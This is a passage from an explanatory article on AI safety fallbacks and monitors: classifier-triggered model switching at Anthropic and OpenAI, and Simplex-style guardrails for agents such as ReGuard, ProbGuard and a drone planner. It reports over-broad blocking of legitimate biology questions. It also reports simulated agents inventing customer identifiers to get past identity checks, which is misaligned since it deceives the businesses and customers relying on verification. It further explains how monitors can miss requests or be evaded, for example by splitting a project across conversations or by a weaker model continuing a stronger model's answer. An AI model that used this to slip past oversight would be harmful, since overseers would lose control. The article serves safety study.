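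In biology, by contrast, Anthropic reduced the range of questions that trigger a switch. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the rules that define which requests the classifier should catch, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), switches on biology fell by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask Fable about symptoms and laboratory results, and health workers could get more help with clinical tasks.

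If the mix of questions stayed the same, at least 85% of the earlier switches in biology were on requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. But fewer switches are an improvement only if the new classifier doesn't miss more harmful requests, and the post gives no figure for how many either version missed.

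Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, probably including the snake venom request. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating parts of a venom that make blood pressure crash. Up to a point, a chemist looking for a medicine and one looking for a poison ask for the same thing, so Anthropic relies on its verification programmes to check who is asking.

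### OpenAI's versions

OpenAI switched models for a similar reason four months before Anthropic. In February 2026 it began rerouting requests that it suspected of cyber misuse from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

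OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the monitors might affect legitimate security work while the company calibrated them. Its example is a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer repairing the code or from a thief who has stolen it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI offered to verify security professionals and give them fuller access.

OpenAI describes a different procedure for its later model GPT-5.6. When the system flags a request in Codex, the company's coding tool, the user waits while a further automated check runs. If the answer passes, it continues on the same model, and if it fails, the user sees a message that OpenAI can't show the content. Users who don't want to wait can send the request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use the extra check. OpenAI promises that this safeguard will never switch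 models without telling the user.

The first alarm therefore triggers a second monitor instead of the fallback, as in Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier. A false alarm delays the answer, but the user still gets it from the model they chose.

OpenAI can also keep the extra check on for a whole account. If someone sends many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity, the check can run on every request from that account to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. It stops after a period without further risky activity. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers API use of models up to GPT-6 Cyber, a customer whose traffic looks suspicious enough gets errors and temporarily loses access, so the fallback is no service at all.

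An account-wide latch is harder to escape than Anthropic's, which lasts for one conversation. It can also catch an attacker who splits a dangerous project across several conversations. But a security researcher's work in the morning may slow down their unrelated requests all afternoon. Separately from its latch, Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default so that it can look for patterns of attack that span many requests.

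In 2025 OpenAI had introduced a switch in the opposite direction, from a simpler model to a more complex one. When ChatGPT detected a sensitive conversation, such as one with a user in acute distress, it could pass it to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. This reversed Sha's principle of falling back to something simple.

It makes sense to choose the fallback model according to the danger. A weaker model is safer when someone asks for malware, because a good answer would do harm, but it might be more likely to harm a person in distress with a careless answer. Neither kind of switch gives engineers a fallback they can verify.

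### A fallback chosen for its weakness

Unlike bubble sort, Opus 5 has not been proven to produce correct output. Anthropic chose it as the fallback for biology because it "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user", and Anthropic relies on the model's training and classifiers to prevent ordinary harm.

A weaker fallback model does support a limited guarantee. Anyone can already ask Opus a dangerous question directly, so if Fable's classifiers flag the question and Opus answers it, the attacker learns only what Opus would have told them anyway. This holds for every question, even if nobody has verified Opus. Switching therefore adds nothing to the risk Anthropic accepted when it released Opus, whereas the Simplex proof shows that the system stays within a fixed safety limit.

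Even this guarantee holds only if the classifiers flag the request and Opus starts from the user's own words. If the classifiers miss a request, Fable answers it with its full capability. If Opus continues an answer that Fable began, the attacker also gets Fable's opening, which might contain the one step that Opus could not have produced.

The fallback must also stay weak, but Anthropic's Opus models are getting stronger. Opus 5.5 is capable enough in biology that Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable's, which send dual-use requests to Opus 5. Requests for cyberattacks go from both Fable and Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 also blocks the request, the user gets a refusal.

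## Does switching work better when the language model takes actions?

Chat services switch between models that nobody can verify to prevent harm that no program can define exactly. Both problems get easier when the language model is an *agent*, meaning that other software carries out what it writes. An agent might write a *tool call*, which is a structured command such as an order to buy an item, or it might write a steering command for a vehicle. The monitor can check the command before the software runs it. Many limits on actions are also exact, such as keeping a shopping cart under $50 or a drone at least two metres from a wall.

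Switching is difficult with an agent because its situation can keep changing after it stops acting, whereas an unfinished answer stays as it is. A car keeps rolling, and an online order may go through at a deadline with the wrong items in it. Stopping can therefore be dangerous, as it was when driverless cars stopped in live traffic. The fallback has to act, and the monitor has to switch to it early enough for it to succeed.

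### Learning which states are recoverable

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, a guardrail that learns the recovery region and the fallback together. They begin with a *margin* ℓ, the distance between the true state of the world and failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopper, it is the budget minus the cart total. The *safety value function* is

*V*(*z*) = max over policies of [min ℓ(*s*ₜ) over all times *t* from now on].

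Here *z* is the guardrail's internal summary of the text it has received, *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A policy's worst moment is when the system comes closest to failure, and the value is the margin at that moment under the best policy. If the best driving takes a car to 6, 3, 1 and then 4 metres from an obstacle, the value is 1. The value is negative if every manoeuvre ends in a crash, even while the car is still 6 metres away. The recovery region contains every state with a value of zero or more.

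Karnik and Bansal's value for offensive text predicted what the language model would do if nobody intervened. ReGuard's value instead estimates what the best policy could still achieve, so the same guardrail can protect different models.

The calculation also scores each action by the lowest margin the system will reach if it takes that action now and follows the best policy afterwards. If the agent's proposed action has a positive score, the system carries it out. Otherwise it carries out the action with the highest score, so the same scores provide both the monitor and the fallback.

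Nobody can calculate these scores exactly from text, so the researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, to estimate them. They used reinforcement learning in a simulator that returned the true margin after every action.

### Steering without a brake

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 metres a second past two round obstacles. Every half second, the controller reads a text description of the car's position and chooses left, right or straight on. The table shows how several controllers did when each drove alone. A failure means hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

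| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, reading text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Reading a description instead of receiving the exact position lowered performance by about eight percentage points. The general models had no training for this task, and newer ones might do better.

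ReGuard's monitor was weaker than its driving. It caught only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback failed to keep the car safe (a true negative rate of 0.56). It let the other 44% through because it overestimated what the fallback could do. It was rarely too cautious, rejecting only 1% of the actions after which the best recovery policy could still have avoided a crash.

Missed detections of this kind are the more serious error for Simplex, because the induction works only if the fallback can handle every state the monitor accepts. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, though they note that statistical methods might provide one after training.

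### Why a next-step warning comes too late

The researchers then put guardrails around three Llama models that drove. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three. For comparison, they trained a version of Llama Guard to predict whether the next action would immediately cause a failure. Its only fallback was to stop.

This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when the monitor raised the alarm, before the car could crash. A real car at that speed would have kept moving. The share of runs that reached the goal was no higher than without a guardrail.

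They also paired the next-step monitor with a real fallback, a steering policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove by itself. Success still didn't improve substantially, because the car's turning radius is at least 12 metres. To miss an obstacle with a radius of 10 metres straight ahead, the car must start turning at least 8.4 metres before the obstacle's edge.

| Distance to the obstacle | Distance after another 5 metres straight on | Next-step monitor | Monitor that checks recovery |
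|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 7 metres | Allows it | Rejects it; the fallback turns and misses the obstacle |
| 7 metres | 2 metres | Allows it | Already too late |
| 2 metres | Collision | Rejects it | Already too late |

The next-step monitor is right about every step but still switches to the fallback too late to save the car. ReGuard avoids much of this problem because its monitor and fallback learn from the same scores.

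### A shopping cart and a stubborn driver

In the shopping test, an agent on a simulated website had to get the total for a cart of up to ten items under $50, and could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, while three untrained Llama models each succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to distinguish between good methods.

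The deadline limits how many items the agent can still remove, so one bad removal can make the cart unrecoverable. Suppose two removals remain and the items cost $40, $30, $20, $15 and $10. Removing the two most expensive leaves $45, so the cart is recoverable. If the agent removes the $10 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $65, which is too much.

A short program could calculate this recovery region exactly by adding up the prices of everything except the most expensive items the agent can still remove. The fallback would remove the most expensive item each time. Engineers could enforce this limit using classic Simplex with a proof, instead of a network that took 150 hours to train. A learned guardrail makes more sense where nobody can write down the region. The program would ignore which items the shopper wanted most, but the test didn't measure that either.

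In the third test, another Llama model acted as the driver, and the guardrail could only advise it. The guardrail gave advice only when its monitor classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. The researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering choice, so the test measured whether its advice could change the driver's action.

An ordinary driver reached the goal in 44.9% of runs without advice and 64.2% with it. A stubborn driver, who did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded especially urgent, improved from 26.4% to 41.6%. The guardrail learned to stress the danger and put its advice in capitals, but the stubborn driver still failed in 57.1% of runs. The guardrail also intervened at 72.4% of the steps, and a real driver who received urgent warnings that often might stop listening.

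ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably detects whether an action led to harm. Harm is easy to detect for a car on an empty track, but much harder for an agent that negotiates a contract. Training also sets the safety limit, so changing it may require retraining.

### Predicting trouble from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk from recordings of the agent's earlier behaviour. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. It then counts how often each situation followed another. In the paper's example, the robot went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.

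These frequencies form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next situation depends only on the current one. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is away. At each step, it has a 60% chance of returning and making the stove safe, a 30% chance of staying away, and a 10% chance of passing the ten-minute limit. The chance that it eventually passes the limit is

0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 14%.

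The chance of remaining safe is therefore 86%. If the operator requires 90%, the monitor intervenes. It can halt the robot, or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent choose again. The warning doesn't override the agent, so only halting is a switch in the Simplex sense.

The researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent.

| Response | Required chance of remaining safe | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
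|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and let the agent choose again | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at the strictest setting prevented most unsafe behaviour, but it also prevented most of the work. Halting may look safer than it is, because no later violation can be recorded once a run has halted. For example, a robot that halts in the hall while the stove is on leaves a hazard that a fallback could remove by turning the stove off.

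Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which doesn't use a language model. In seven simulated scenarios, the monitor always raised the alarm before the car broke a traffic rule or crashed. The longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but at the setting that produced it, the monitor also flagged every safe run. At a setting with no false alarms, warnings ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. The shortest of these is useless because a single check takes about 0.1 seconds.

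Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. The researchers calculated that a statistical guarantee needs at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. The chain also describes only one agent's behavior, so a new language model would need new recordings. A low chance of remaining safe also doesn't show whether a fallback could still help, which a recovery region is meant to show.

### Keeping every fallback open

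A language model can also serve as the monitor for a conventional controller, but it may take seconds to answer. A chat service can hold text back during a slow check, whereas a drone in flight needs a plan for the meantime. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, divided the work into three parts:

1. A fast detector turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this with scenes from earlier normal flights and raises an alarm if nothing similar exists.
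2. A slower language model then decides whether the unusual object is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use.
3. While the language model works, the flight controller follows a path from which every fallback on offer is still possible.

Suppose the drone could land in a field or a car park, and the answer takes up to 1.5 seconds. The controller plans a route to each place, with the same first 1.5 seconds of flight, so it can fly that part before choosing a landing site. In practice, the drone slows down and descends to keep both routes open.

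The paper proves that at least one fallback is always available, and that the drone reaches, within a fixed time, whichever one the language model chooses. The proof assumes that a feasible set of plans exists at the start, that the drone moves as its equations predict, and that the language model's answer arrives before the deadline.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. It did so in 23% of scenarios with an earlier planner that ignored the language model's delay, and in 15% with one that planned a recovery only after detecting danger.

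The theorem doesn't guarantee that the language model chooses correctly. In a separate test on descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. An object that the fast detector misses never reaches the language model.

### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

An agent must still be able to do its job when its unsafe actions are blocked. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents safely completed fewer than 5% of their tasks.

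Much of the problem came from agents inventing user identifiers to get past the step where they had to establish the customer's identity. A monitor that checks only whether an identifier is present would accept an invented one. The monitor could instead check whether the customer typed that identifier, which is also an exact test.

The agents rarely recovered from a block. GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21% of the time in simpler tasks and almost never in complex shop tasks. The checks also made conversations longer and more expensive, which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

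Dantas and colleagues treat this as the difference between *action-level safety*, which concerns each command separately, and *task-level safety*, which requires the whole task to be both correct and safe. In their survey of 38 studies, they call it the field's most consequential experimental finding but give the evidence their lowest rating because it comes from a single study. Both models are also fairly small, and stronger agents may recover better.

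The survey describes a more encouraging result from Agent-C, a system that makes the model write a permitted tool call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The tests differ from Sah's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that giving an agent an alternative action helps more than refusing. Agent-C replaces single actions, and Dantas and colleagues found no system among their 38 studies that replaces a longer part of a plan with one that follows the rules.

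### Simplex around the whole system

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles, drones and robots that use language models and similar systems. The paper separates *capability* from *authority*. The language model can contribute to perception and planning, but its proposals reach the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold.

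For a small violation, the system would reject or modify a single action. If uncertainty grows too large or an important assumption fails, it would switch to a verified controller that brakes, hovers or limits speed.

The proposal depends on the monitor receiving a correct description of the world. If the perception software leaves out a pedestrian, the monitor can apply its rules perfectly and still approve a fatal command. Zheng and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also warn that choosing an alarm threshold through testing provides evidence about past behaviour, not a formal guarantee. They recommend starting with components that have an exact test of correctness, then combining them into larger systems, and directly verifying the large models last. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

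### Tests outside simulation

The results for ReGuard, ProbGuard and Sah's customer service agents come only from simulations, but companies do run guardrails on real agents. According to Dantas and colleagues, Meta uses LlamaFirewall, which looks for jailbreaks, signs that an agent has departed from its goal, and insecure code. LlamaFirewall reportedly cut the attack success rate to 1.75%, but this was measured on a benchmark rather than on Meta's own traffic.

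Sinha and colleagues flew their system on a real drone. Its task was to land on a red box, with a blue box and a hovering zone as fallbacks. It landed on the blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and went to the hovering zone when drones occupied both. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, but the language model correctly let the landing continue.

These flights show that the parts can work together on real hardware, but a handful of staged scenes is too few to establish how often they would fail. The drone also relied on a remote language model. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds to answer on average, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. The researchers did not resolve what the drone should do if the answer arrives too late.
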